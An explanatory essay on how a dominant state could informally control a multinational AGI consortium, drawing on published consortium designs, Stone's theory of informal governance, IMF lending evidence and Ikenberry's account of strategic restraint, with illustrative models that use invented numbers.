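# How a leading state could control a multinational AGI consortium

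## The proposals for a joint AGI project

An AGI consortium is a project that several governments fund and oversee together to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all the economically useful mental work that people can do. No such consortium exists, but researchers have published several designs for one since 2023. In most of the designs that name a leader, the leader is the United States.

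A project's leading state is the member with the most power in the project's field. Part of its influence would be formal control, meaning the votes, vetoes and other rights that the founding agreement gives it. Political scientists have found that powerful members of existing international organizations also use informal control, getting their way by going outside the organization's normal procedures. A leading state's scope for informal control in an AGI project depends on practical matters, such as who runs the data centres and who employs the engineers, and the published designs differ a good deal on these.

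### What a consortium would do

Most of the money would go to training. A modern AI model consists largely of a very long list of numbers called model weights. During training, a program feeds the model huge amounts of data and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its output. This takes compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Developers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2×10^25 FLOP. That is 10,000 times the figure for GPT-2, and he thinks another 10,000-fold increase is possible by 2030.

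Training is also the stage where pooling money makes the most sense. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, point out that the cost of using a model grows with the number of users and falls on each country separately, while training is one large outlay that stays the same however many countries benefit. The size of that outlay is uncertain. Abecassis and colleagues project about $6.6 billion for the leading training run of 2028, but warn that the method is unreliable. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade.

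The consortium would then have to store the weights somewhere. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, describes them as just a list of numbers. They are hard to guard because anyone who copies the list and has enough compute can run the model without repeating the training. The members would also have to decide on deployment, or putting a trained model to use. A model can be deployed outside the project, as when companies pay for access, or inside it, as when engineers use it to design its successor. The members would also share the returns, which include profits, access to the models, and any scientific or military results the models produce.

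### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill's plan, which the research organization Forethought published in January 2026, is the most specific of the designs and includes a draft treaty. He takes the name from Intelsat, the international body that built the first global satellite communications network. Nine states would set up the consortium as founding members and hold special rights in it. Five of them (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share secret intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) supply essential parts of the chip industry.

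Taiwan also does, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later. He presumes that the United States would not accept China as a founder. He concedes that such a small group is unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any meaningful international say over AGI.

The founders would invest in proportion to their equity, and the plan divides the equity as follows.

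| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founding members together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% (half in equal parts per country, half by population) |
| Later investors, including companies | 23%, on sale in stages |

A country is in good standing if it does not attack the consortium's members or train frontier models (models at the leading edge of capability) without the consortium's permission. Votes are proportional to equity, but companies get none. The eight junior founders would average less than 2% each. The American majority could be larger in practice than 52%, because part of the equity would start out unsold and companies could end up with another part. If only the founders' shares counted at first, the United States would cast 52 of 67 votes, or 78%.

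A simple majority would decide most questions, so the United States could decide them alone, but a short list of major decisions would need wider agreement. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that other countries need meaningful influence over only a few decisions, and that letting the United States run the project day to day makes the plan more feasible and less bureaucratic.

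The consortium would contract the technical work to one or more operating companies, and MacAskill mentions Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as candidates. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and it would own the resulting models. Half of its compute would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Nobody in a member country could train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP, about fifty times Belfield's figure for GPT-4, without the consortium's approval. MacAskill worries that the United States might seize the data centres once AGI exists, so he proposes shutdown switches and splitting the encrypted weights among the founders.

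He calls the note closer to work in progress than Forethought's usual publications, has no current plans to take it further, and expects it to be "almost certainly off-base in the specifics", so the percentages deserve little weight. The division of labour behind them, in which one state manages the project and consults the others on large questions, deserves more weight because it reappears in a stronger form in Belfield's design.

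### Other designs

Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western AI companies. He considers several ways of sharing decisions, including consensus, one vote per state, and votes weighted by contribution, and finds that each risks gridlock or the United States being outvoted. He thinks it more likely that the US government would be the "primary decision-maker" and would notify or consult everyone else. The data centres would be in the United States, and American security agencies would handle their physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting.

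Belfield bases the partnership on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies help pay and get limited access while the United States has first access to the aircraft's capabilities. Allies might use the trained model through a central service, or licensed bodies in each country might receive the weights under monitoring. Allies would have no votes, but they could bargain before joining, object afterwards and, in the end, leave. Belfield still ranks such a partnership above a private or purely national project on legitimacy, safety and resistance to misuse, but last on feasibility.

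*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a much more restrictive project, in which MAGIC would be the only body permitted to develop advanced AI. Every signatory would ban training runs above a set amount of compute and have its cloud-computing companies enforce the ban. MAGIC would build models slowly, stopping whenever it could not show that the last one was safe, and would share the benefits among all signatories. The site would be geopolitically neutral. Powerful states "like the U.S. and China" could champion the project, but the proposal does not specify voting shares and leaves political feasibility aside. These are large omissions for the question of control, because a monopoly on advanced AI would make MAGIC more valuable to whichever state came to dominate it.

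A third group of proposals follows the model of CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, where governments share equipment that none could easily afford alone. The London policy institute Chatham House notes that each CERN member has a single vote and that its council decides by simple majority, and argues that this keeps any one state from abusing its position. This is the opposite of MacAskill's rule. But some advocates of a "CERN for AI" want it to do safety research and leave building frontier models to others. Such a laboratory would depend on companies for access to the best systems, and equal votes would do little to change that. Chatham House observes that most of the leading companies are in the United States and China.

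Brundage proposes a more ambitious plan, in which a growing coalition of countries and companies would first build highly secure data centres, then agree on a safety plan, and only then push AI well beyond human ability and distribute it around the world. He says his definition leaves open how decisions get made. He is more definite about security, suggesting that the US National Security Agency might regularly test the project's defences, though he admits that such help could turn into capture by the national security state.

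The blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues, published in November 2025, excludes both superpowers. It proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries that are strong in AI but lack the scale to stay at the frontier alone. The partnership would have a few core facilities and would accept contributions of money, data, staff or computing capacity. Appointed managers would have wide freedom under the oversight of the member states. The blueprint gives no member a built-in lead, but the United States would still have some influence because the project would rely on chips from US companies, at least at first.

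All of these plans require governments to negotiate new arrangements. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes an alternative without a consortium, in which one or more ordinary companies would develop AGI. Investors anywhere in the world, including foreign governments, could buy voting shares. He suggests a high ceiling, perhaps 20%, on any single country's holding. The host government would promise not to nationalize the company or force foreigners to sell, and the company could place data centres abroad to make seizure harder. Bostrom argues that property law is older and more robust than any institution governments might create for AGI, and that the present situation is already fairly close to his model.

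The host government could still block a product, halt the development of more advanced models or insist on vetting technical staff. Much of a leading state's discretion comes from having the company on its territory, so it would keep that discretion even without a treaty.

### Why the United States leads in most plans

MacAskill argues for an American majority on the grounds that the most likely alternative to an international project is American domination anyway. Estimates of each country's share of AI compute support his argument. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Abecassis and colleagues use an older Epoch AI count of large chip clusters, which put the American share at about three-quarters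 and the Chinese share at 15% as of May 2025. The two counts measure different things, so the difference between them is not evidence that either country's share has fallen. In the main scenario of Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, the American share would still be a little under 70% in 2031.

Ownership is just as lopsided. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips.

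Frontier model development is similarly concentrated in a few countries. Poleg, who charts Epoch AI's database of notable models, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used in frontier training. But Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. The three contractors that MacAskill mentions are all American companies or owned by one.

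Companies own these chips, so the US government would have to reach them through law and contracts. Bostrom describes how it already does this with arms manufacturers, through security clearances, export rules, resident inspectors and the power to require them to fill government orders first. American companies also depend on foreign suppliers. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and the Dutch firm ASML supplies machines that chipmakers need. Belfield thinks this dependence gives the allies some leverage, since they could threaten to build a joint project of their own. He doubts how effective the threat would be, because the East Asian allies rely on the United States for their defence.

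The theory of informal control does not require the leading state to be the United States. Bostrom's company could be based in any technologically capable country. In a partnership of bridge powers, one member could become the leading state if it supplied most of the money or the data centres. China would be the leading state in a consortium that grew up around Chinese companies.

### Five channels of informal control

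A channel is a function of the project through which a state can exercise informal control. An AGI consortium would have at least five channels.

- The operating company would make the daily technical choices, and a leading state with legal or commercial power over that company could influence them before any vote.
- The data centres would answer in practice to whoever has custody of them, meaning physical possession together with legal authority over the place where they stand.
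- Security clearance would let the state that vets the staff decide which foreign engineers and officials see the important work.
- Emergency authority over deployment would matter when events move faster than the members can meet, because somebody would have to decide at once whether to use a model or shut it off.
- The model weights and results would give their holder the use of the finished product, whatever the treaty provides about ownership.

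No multinational AGI consortium exists, so any claim about how a leading state would use these channels is a forecast based on theory and the history of other organizations.

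## How powerful states control organizations outside the voting rules

Much of the research on informal control is about the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments short of foreign currency. The United States has only about 17% of the votes there. Yet *The Scope of IMF Conditionality* (Stone 2008) argues that the United States, which IMF insiders often call the "G1", can take temporary control when it cares enough about a decision. Randall Stone has developed a general theory of how a minority shareholder can take control this way and why the other members tolerate it.

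### Three kinds of power

In *Informal governance in international organizations*, Stone (2013) distinguishes formal, informal and structural power. Formal power, which rests on votes and other written rights, determines what the organization does in ordinary times. Informal power works outside the normal procedures, as when a state lobbies the organization's chief executive or shapes the agenda before a meeting. Using informal power has drawbacks for the state.

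Structural power comes from a state's options outside the organization. A state has this power when it has attractive alternatives to cooperating and using them would harm the other members. The other members have no reason to make concessions if the state's departure would not harm them, or if they doubt it will leave because it has no better alternative. Structural power works best when the state never has to use it openly, but sometimes it must. Stone's *Controlling Institutions* gives the example of the United States sidelining the UN Security Council when the Council failed to support American policy in the former Yugoslavia and Iraq.

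The IMF's procedures show how informal power works. Its Executive Board, whose directors represent the member states, almost always approves loans unanimously. The directors cannot amend a proposed loan, because the staff have already negotiated it with the borrower, so anyone who can shape the proposal early has a lot of influence over the result. The staff also keep their most important negotiating papers from the directors.

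Stone thinks these rules help the United States, although they look like protection against political interference. The American director routinely interviewed the heads of IMF missions to Latin America before and after their trips. In major crises, senior US Treasury officials got involved in the details of the negotiations. The IMF is based in Washington, and no other member has diplomatic resources comparable to those of the United States. Most members tolerate this involvement because their interests rarely conflict with American ones over any particular loan.

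### Why weaker states accept the arrangement

A state with good alternatives has trouble making a believable promise to obey every vote. If it loses a vote on something it considers vital, and would do better by acting alone than by accepting the result, it will probably act alone, whatever treaty it signed. The other members can foresee this when they negotiate the treaty, so they cannot rely on the promise. A weaker state can make the same promise more credibly because breaking it would leave that state worse off.

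If the founders of an organization write strict rules, the leading state might walk out at the first serious conflict. Stone argues that founders usually settle on an exchange instead. The leading state gets temporary control when its interests are intense. In return, weaker states get a larger share of the formal votes than their resources would justify, and those votes count in ordinary times. The members rarely write this bargain down, and they don't need to, because a powerful state can usually exert influence unless the rules make it difficult.

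The bargain lasts only if membership is worth more to the weaker states than leaving, counting both its formal and informal features. Political scientists call this a participation constraint, and it limits how often the leading state can override the rules (set them aside to get its way). Overriding the rules must also have a downside for the leading state, usually bad publicity, or it would override them routinely. But the leading state has a participation constraint too. If the downside is too great, it may lose interest in the organization, and the others will lose the benefits of its participation.

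The bargain also depends on members wanting broadly the same thing in the long run. Stone thinks this is why governments gave the IMF's staff so much freedom. The main shareholders agreed on sound budgets and open markets, and disagreed mostly about when to make exceptions. Members of an AGI consortium might agree that the project should build AGI safely, but it is much less clear that they would agree on who should be able to use it.

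### Which designs make informal control easy

Stone expects organizations to be run more informally where power is more unequal and the leading state's interests are more volatile. If a leading state could foresee all its vital interests, it could ask for vetoes over those subjects and accept the ordinary rules for the rest. When it cannot foresee them, it needs a more general way out of the ordinary rules. Stone points out that the European Union makes decisions more informally in security policy than in trade. As power spreads and more states can manipulate the agenda, he expects close cooperation to require more transparent and legalistic rules.

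Informal influence also depends on the kind of authority that members delegate. Executive discretion makes it easy, because a government can talk privately to a manager who doesn't have to justify the decision in public. Judicial procedure makes it harder, because judges have to give legal reasons and any government that pressures them looks illegitimate. Legislative bodies are in between, because their debates are open and the participants are states, but a powerful member can still influence what reaches the agenda.

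Stone's example of judicial procedure is the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose panels decide trade disputes according to rules and precedent. But legal procedure only partly protects an organization from powerful states. In *The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations*, Malis, Rosendorff and Smith cite research that found WTO judges avoided ruling against the United States for fear of its reaction. They also note that the Trump administration effectively suspended the WTO's appeals body.

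By these criteria, an AGI consortium would probably be prone to informal control. The United States has most of the world's AI compute, and its view of what is at stake could change quickly as models improve. Most published designs also leave daily decisions to managers. The other members could insist on courts and detailed rules, as governments did in trade, where they expected their interests to conflict for a long time. This would probably slow the project, which is a serious drawback if its members think they are in a race.

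### Evidence from the IMF

Stone tested the theory on conditionality, the policy reforms that a government promises in return for an IMF loan. He used IMF records for the 96 countries that had programmes between 1992 and 2002. He sorted the conditions into 19 categories, from limits on public borrowing to privatization, and counted how many categories applied at each test date. In an average month, six categories were due for testing at the next review.

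If the theory is right, American intervention should reduce the number of conditions on an IMF loan, because its purpose is to do a favour for a friendly government. The United States should intervene only for countries that matter to it, and only when they badly need the money, since a government has little reason to ask for a favour at other times. A rival theory holds that the IMF's staff want to expand their own influence, in which case they should impose the most conditions on the most desperate borrowers.

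Stone found that the IMF was 39% more likely to approve programmes for countries that received American foreign aid. Development aid from other rich countries had no discernible effect. Recipients of American aid also faced fewer categories of conditions, but only if they were at least as financially vulnerable as the average participant. In his data, that level of vulnerability meant spending at least 18% of export earnings on debt payments and having at least 10% of debt due within a year. He found no sign that the IMF used borrowers' desperation to impose more conditions.

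The selectivity is the most persuasive part of this evidence, because favoured countries should get lenient terms all the time if the IMF were simply an American tool. The approval estimate is weaker, as it only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. Stone could observe only whether a programme began, so he had to use a statistical model to separate the government's decision to apply from the IMF's decision to approve. Countries that get American aid may also differ from others in ways the model does not capture.

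The Mexican financial crisis of 1995 shows how the United States can get an exception. *Do We Really Know What We Think We Know About the Politics of IMF Lending?* (Copelovitch and Powers, 2021) describes a sharply divided IMF board. The United States wanted a large IMF loan, while European governments wanted a smaller one and more American money. Congress had balked at the Clinton administration's proposed $40 billion rescue, and the Treasury could find only $20 billion from a fund it controlled. The IMF provided the larger loan that the United States wanted, though it was still smaller than American officials thought necessary.

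### A simplified model of overriding and leaving

*Controlling Institutions* (Stone 2011) sets out the theory as a formal game. A much cruder model with invented numbers is enough to show how the two participation constraints interact, though its results are not estimates.

In each period, the leading state overrides the rules if its stake in the decision is greater than the political cost of overriding. Let v be a member's ordinary benefit from belonging, p the chance of an override, L the member's loss when one happens, and o the value of staying out. The member stays if

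v − pL ≥ o.

With v = 10, L = 40 and o = 4, the member stays as long as p is no more than (10 − 4)/40 = 0.15, or an override in about three periods out of twenty. Changing one number at a time gives the following results.

| Case | v | L | o | Highest tolerable p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 40 | 4 | 0.15 |
| Overrides do twice as much harm | 10 | 80 | 4 | 0.075 |
| Staying out is worth nothing | 10 | 40 | 0 | 0.25 |
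| Staying out is worth almost as much as belonging | 10 | 40 | 8 | 0.05 |

The designers cannot choose p directly, but they can affect how much political damage the leading state suffers from overriding, for instance by requiring it to explain itself in public. Suppose the leading state's stake in each period is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. If the damage is 60, it will override 40% of the time and the members in the starting case will leave. They will stay only if the damage is at least 85.

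Suppose ordinary membership is worth 9.5 to the leading state and acting alone is worth 10. The state will stay only if the option to override is worth at least 0.5 on average. At a cost of 90, it overrides a tenth of the time and gains an average of 5 when it does, so the option is worth exactly 0.5. Because the other members will stay only if the cost is at least 85, the organization survives only if the cost is between 85 and 90. If acting alone were worth 11, the leading state would leave unless the cost was below about 83, and no design could keep everyone in.

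The value of staying out of an AGI consortium would depend heavily on the treaty. Under a monopoly like the one Hausenloy and colleagues propose, staying out would be worth little, so members might put up with a lot of abuse. Staying out would be worth more if middle powers had a credible rival project.

The formula also assumes that there will be many more periods. This is reasonable for the IMF, which makes loans every year, but might be badly wrong for AGI. If a single override could give the leading state permanent control of the technology, the other members might never get their share of the bargain in later periods. They would then have reason to refuse even a small chance of an override.

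### Staff who anticipate the leading state's wishes

Stone's theory focuses on the states. Malis and colleagues (2026) model the role of an organization's permanent staff, or secretariat, and find that staff may favour the leading state even if nobody lobbies them.

The model has a secretariat, a leading state and a large number of other members, and the World Bank serves as its real-world reference point. Each possible project has some value for economic development and some political value to the leading state. Everyone knows the political value, but nobody knows the development value exactly. The secretariat and the states each have their own imperfect information about it. A decision then goes through these steps:

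1. The secretariat looks at its information and decides whether to recommend the project.
2. If it does, it shows that information to all the states.
3. The leading state and the other members each support or oppose the project.
4. The project goes ahead if its supporters have at least half of the weighted votes.

In the main version of the model, the leading state cares only about political value and its share of the cost. The other members care about development value, their own private interests and cost. The secretariat wants as many approvals as possible and has no opinion about which projects are good, but preparing a proposal takes work and a rejection damages its reputation. If preparing a proposal lowers the secretariat's payoff by 1, a rejection lowers it by 2 more and an approval raises it by 4, the secretariat will recommend a project only if it thinks the chance of approval is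 at least 50%.

This lets the leading state's votes influence the secretariat before any vote is held. If the leading state's share of the votes is α, a project it supports needs (1 − 2α)/(2 − 2α) of the other members' votes to pass, and a project it opposes needs 1/(2 − 2α). With a 16% share, about what the United States has at the World Bank, these fractions are 40% and 60%. With a 30% share, they are 29% and 71%. The secretariat knows this, so it requires less evidence of development value before recommending projects that the leading state likes. Malis and colleagues call this "shading" its recommendations.

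Politically favoured projects therefore turn out worse for development on average because they had to meet a lower standard, even though the leading state has no preference for bad projects. An outside observer could find this pattern and wrongly conclude that someone had pressured the staff.

In the model, the effect weakens as the secretariat's expertise, meaning the accuracy of its information, increases. When that information is poor, members rely more on their own and disagree with one another, so a project's support could easily end up between 40% and 60%, where the leading state's votes decide the outcome. When the secretariat's information is very good, the members all give it the most weight, so almost all of them support a good project and almost none support a bad one. It then makes little difference whether a project needs 40% or 60%, so the secretariat has little reason to favour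 the leading state.

The organization needs a secretariat with moderate expertise. More expertise can help the leading state at first, because a more confident secretariat recommends more projects of every kind. Beyond a certain point, the leading state gets fewer of the projects it wants and may prefer to leave. If expertise is too low, the other members may leave, since they could do as well by choosing projects themselves.

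The members can also gain by giving the leading state a fairly large vote, because otherwise the secretariat may hold back proposals it doubts will pass. But members will not join if the leading state's share gets too close to half, because the secretariat would then mostly choose projects to suit that state. As Malis and colleagues recount, the United States provided about 60% of the IMF's original funds but accepted a 30% limit on its votes. Its chief negotiator, Harry Dexter White, doubted that many countries would join an organization that one or two powers could control. The political scientist John Ikenberry calls this kind of self-limitation strategic restraint.

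MacAskill's plan would give the United States 52%, outside the range the model covers. Allies would have reason to join only if a project run largely on American terms were still better than their alternatives, as MacAskill believes it would be.

The result about expertise also depends on the secretariat telling every member what it knows. In Stone's account of the IMF, however, American officials know much more than the other directors. If an AGI project's engineers shared their findings mainly with the leading state, greater expertise could well strengthen that state's position. Malis and colleagues support their theoretical model with existing research and the history of voting shares, but they do not test the effect of expertise directly.

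### Objections and replies

Some scholars doubt that informality has much to do with power. Stone summarizes a study by Mareike Kleine, who found that EU governments often depart from the voting procedures in their treaties. She argues that they do this to accommodate a government when a law would cause it serious trouble at home, while trying to discourage governments from inventing such trouble. On this account, informal exceptions can benefit any member and help keep cooperation going.

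Kleine's explanation could apply to an AGI consortium, where a small member might need an exception to satisfy its parliament. But the EU is a poor test of what a single dominant state would do, because several of its members are powerful. Stone expects a few large states to share informal influence in such a case. Evidence that exceptions go to whichever government has the worst domestic problem would support Kleine's explanation, while evidence that they go mostly to the strongest state and its friends would support Stone's.

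Verdier (2015), in *The dilemma of informal governance with outside option as solution*, makes the related criticism that Stone's argument applies to a superpower but not to countries of similar strength. Stone's theory would therefore be of little use for understanding the partnership of "bridge powers" that Abecassis and colleagues propose, unless one member became much stronger than the others.

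Copelovitch and Powers challenge the IMF evidence. Many studies measure a country's closeness to the United States by how similarly the two vote in the UN General Assembly. Copelovitch and Powers think this is a poor measure because the votes are not binding and governments face few consequences for casting them. They compared it with two other measures, based on which treaties countries have joined and which international organizations they belong to, using data going back to 1974.

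The results differed considerably between measures. On the UN measure, a country one standard deviation further from the United States was about 3.5 percentage points less likely to start an IMF programme in a given year. On the treaty measure, such a country was about 6 points more likely to start one, and its loan was about 60% larger. The treaty result is the opposite of what American favouritism should produce. Membership of international organizations had no clear relationship with a country's chance of starting a programme.

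However, these findings weaken Stone's study less than they weaken the wider literature. His result on loan approvals depends on American aid, which Copelovitch and Powers did not test as an alternative measure. He included UN voting in the same analysis and found no effect. Copelovitch and Powers also looked mainly for an average effect across borrowers, whereas Stone predicts favours only for important countries in trouble. Their results on the number of conditions mostly agree with his. Countries further from the United States faced more conditions when distance was measured by UN voting, by treaties or by one of the two measures of shared organizations.

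The argument about the other large shareholders is harder to answer. The United States, Germany, Japan, Britain and France tend to favour the same borrowers, and a borrower's average closeness to all five often explained IMF decisions just as well as its closeness to the United States alone. Some apparent American influence may therefore be the joint influence of five governments that agree. When they disagree, the United States can lose. In 1989, British and German opposition delayed an increase in a loan to Mexico that the United States strongly supported.

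Malis and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Forster, Honig and Kentikelenis of board members' comments in 3,111 IMF discussions of developing countries. The comments of all five governments reflected their own trade and aid interests. This is good evidence that national interests affect supposedly technical discussions, but it does not show that the United States dominates the other four governments. Stone's finding that only American aid predicted approval is still better evidence of US dominance, although it covers only one decade.

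The United States also loses many ordinary votes. Malis and colleagues report that it opposed more than 100 development bank loans on environmental grounds between 1992 and 1996, and the banks approved nearly all of them. These losses are compatible with Stone's theory, under which a leading state should accept defeat when the stakes are low. But this makes the theory harder to test. Unless researchers measure the stakes in advance, they can explain any defeat by saying that the United States did not care enough.

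The last disagreement is about whether good alternatives strengthen a leading state. Copelovitch and Powers argue that such alternatives can weaken it. In 1995, the Europeans would have been happy for the United States to rescue Mexico with American money. They suspected that the United States could do more alone and was trying to pass the cost to the IMF. On this reading, the IMF approved the large loan because American officials had shown that they could not raise enough money themselves.

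Even if this is right about Mexico, it doesn't refute Stone, because he counts an alternative as structural power only if using it would harm the other members. An American rescue of Mexico would have helped them. By the same test, the United States would have structural power over an AGI consortium only if building AGI alone would leave the other members worse off. Some might welcome an American project if the United States paid for everything and shared the benefits. But if they expected it to leave them dependent on American decisions, a threat to leave the consortium would probably give the United States a good deal of leverage.

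## What the leading state would concede in the treaty, and what it would keep

If the United States could realistically build AGI alone, it would need a reason to accept any limits. The theory of strategic restraint provides one and indicates when that reason would no longer apply.

### Why a dominant state limits itself

*After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2000) examines the choices of states that emerge from a great war much stronger than everyone else. Such a state can dominate the others, abandon them to their disputes, or try to build an order they will support willingly. Building an order is difficult because weaker states fear that the winner will later dominate or abandon them anyway.

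Strategic restraint is meant to calm that fear. The winner joins institutions that limit how it can use its power, and in return the weaker states commit to rules that suit it. The winner gives up some immediate gains for an arrangement that may outlast its advantage. In Stone's account, the leading state keeps a way around the rules for the cases it cares about most, whereas in Ikenberry's it benefits from convincing the others that the rules will usually hold.

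What the leading state would concede depends heavily on how it expects its power to change. In *Power and liberal order*, Ikenberry (2005) argues that a state expecting its advantages to fade has an incentive to establish rules that will protect it when it is weaker. He thought the United States would want such rules before China and India grew much stronger. He wrote that it would have an incentive to reduce its commitments only if it believed its dominance would last forever.

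The leading state also concedes more when it wants more from its partners. After the Second World War, the United States wanted to unite Western Europe, tie Germany to the West and support centrist democratic governments. It could not achieve all this by force, so it accepted NATO and other multilateral institutions. In East Asia it was dominant but wanted less, so it made pacts with individual countries, a pattern Ikenberry calls "hub and spoke", and kept more freedom of action.

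This comparison suggests an alternative to a consortium, in which the United States makes separate deals with the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. These deals might provide much of what the United States would gain by joining a consortium. MacAskill (2026) lists those gains in *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, a footnoted version of his plan, including shared costs, foreign researchers and a secure supply of advanced chips.

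Ikenberry argues against such deals because they require constant bargaining, even if the stronger side usually wins, whereas a multilateral agreement settles the obligations in advance. His argument is strong when a state needs many kinds of help from many countries, but weaker when it needs a few specific things from a few suppliers.

### How institutions make the promise believable

Weaker states need some reason to believe a powerful state's promises. Ikenberry compares the problem to domestic politics under a constitution. A party that loses an election accepts the result because the winner cannot use one victory to keep power permanently. Institutions between states can have a similar effect if they limit what a state gains from a temporary advantage. Ikenberry writes that stable orders have "low returns to power and high returns to institutions" (quoted in Roland's 2003 review of the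 book).

Ikenberry thinks democracies can bind themselves more firmly than other states. The United States makes foreign policy fairly openly and through several institutions, so it surprises other governments less often. Those governments can also lobby its decision-makers, which he calls having "voice opportunities". Membership of many overlapping organizations makes each commitment harder to drop.

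Ikenberry's historical evidence comes from three peace settlements. In 1815, a proposed security guarantee among the European powers failed, mainly because undemocratic governments could not make binding commitments. His clearest example is the highly personal foreign policy of Tsar Alexander of Russia. In 1919, the leading Western powers were democracies and a bargain was within reach, but he thinks Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness and poor American diplomacy helped ruin it. Only the settlement after 1945 comes close to his model. Three cases is a very small sample, and he acknowledges that the Cold War gave the Western allies another reason to cooperate.

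An AGI project would probably lose some of the advantages that Ikenberry attributes to democracy. Allies can anticipate and influence American policy only if they can see what Washington is considering. If American agencies classified most information about the models, foreign governments would get about as much warning of a decision as they would from a less open state.

### Whether the limits hold when they become costly

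Realists, who explain international order mainly by the distribution of power, doubt that institutions do much to restrain a dominant state. In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Schweller (2001) praises *After Victory* as a first step but doubts that "binding institutions" such as NATO and the WTO effectively limit such a state. Realists worry that a leading state will observe limits while they constrain it little and drop them once they stop it from doing something important.

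Ikenberry's own account partly supports this objection. He concedes that even in postwar Europe, his best case, "the actual restraints on American policy were minimal". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made a similar concession at Davos in January 2026, when he said that the strongest powers would "exempt themselves when convenient" (quoted in *Don't Give Up on Global Order*, 2026).

Ikenberry's main reply draws on what happened after the Cold War. If a common enemy were all that had held the Western allies together, NATO should have weakened after the Soviet collapse, and Europe and Japan should have started to balance against the United States. Neither had happened when he wrote, and he credits institutions that made American power less threatening. Unlike the realists, he thinks a dominant state cannot build a lasting order with threats and inducements alone, so a sensible leader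 restrains itself to win agreement.

This is good evidence that the allies preferred to stay, but weaker evidence that the rules restrained the United States. The allies may have stayed because the rules made them safer, or because American power was too great to resist, a realist explanation that Ikenberry himself discusses.

Ikenberry has since become much more worried about American conduct. In *Why American Power Endures* (2022), he still argued that the American-led order was not in decline. In February 2026, he told an interviewer that the Trump administration was "actively trying to dismantle the system" (Maben 2026, *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0*). He expects NATO to survive because the United States cannot formally leave without an act of Congress, but he says the president can hollow it out.

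Ikenberry blames an "executive order presidency", in which the president can damage international arrangements without oversight from Congress. He also says that other countries now know a president like Trump can return, and that polarized societies find it harder to make international commitments. He thinks Congress would have to take back some of its powers before allies trusted the United States again. This weakens the argument that democracies are better at binding themselves, because that argument depends on policy being hard for one person to reverse. An AGI treaty that relied on presidential promises would have the same weakness.

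The administration also appears to reject the premise of strategic restraint. Kupchan and Trubowitz (2025) write in *A Middle Way for American Foreign Policy* that the administration believes international pacts degrade American power. A government that believes this would see a treaty limit as a loss with no gain in return.

The realist account does not fully explain this behaviour either. If the limits were as light as Ikenberry thought, the United States had little to gain by abandoning them. How long restraint lasts seems to depend at least as much on domestic politics as on how burdensome the limits are.

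### Restraint when the lead might grow

Strategic restraint works partly as insurance against decline, so it appeals most to a leader that expects its lead to shrink. American officials could find evidence that their lead will shrink or that it will last. In *Network and Structural Power*, Drezner (2026) identifies four trends that he thinks are weakening American leverage in general. But the compute forecast discussed earlier still puts the United States far ahead in 2031, and AGI could widen the lead if models speed up the development of their successors.

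A large lead can make an agreement more or less likely. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry argues that a bigger gap puts the leader in a better position to trade restraint for favourable rules, and gives weaker states more reason to want an agreement. In his later article, he notes that the leader also loses less by refusing one when the gap is bigger. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how long the leader expects the gap to last, so an AGI project expected to produce a permanent lead would undermine the case for restraint.

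MacAskill and Rose Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, describe how a lead could become permanent. Their argument has three steps:

1. The project's governing board decides what values and instructions to train into the AGI, and so has ultimate authority over its behaviour.
2. AGI quickly leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.
3. The project becomes so much more capable than everyone else that it could disarm its rivals, or stop them from building superintelligence of their own.

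After that, the project would share power only if it chose to. MacAskill and Hadshar stress that this depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid progress lasts, and how well the project can manage without outsiders. They also consider the possibility that bottlenecks slow progress and competitors soon catch up.

If their scenario is right, the leading state's promise to repay its allies later is hard to believe. Suppose that the allies' cooperation is worth b to it each year, and that q is the chance each year that it will still need them the next year. It will keep its promises as long as its gain from breaking them, G, satisfies

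G ≤ bq/(1 − q).

With invented values of b = 2 and q = 0.9, the expected value of future cooperation is 18, so the leading state would resist fairly large temptations. If q falls to 0.5, that value drops to 2. An override that settled matters permanently would push q towards zero and make G enormous.

The members' calculation changes too. In the earlier model, they could tolerate a 15% chance of an override per period, but over ten periods that makes at least one override about 80% likely. Even a 2% chance per period adds up to about 18%, which could be too high if a single override were irreversible.

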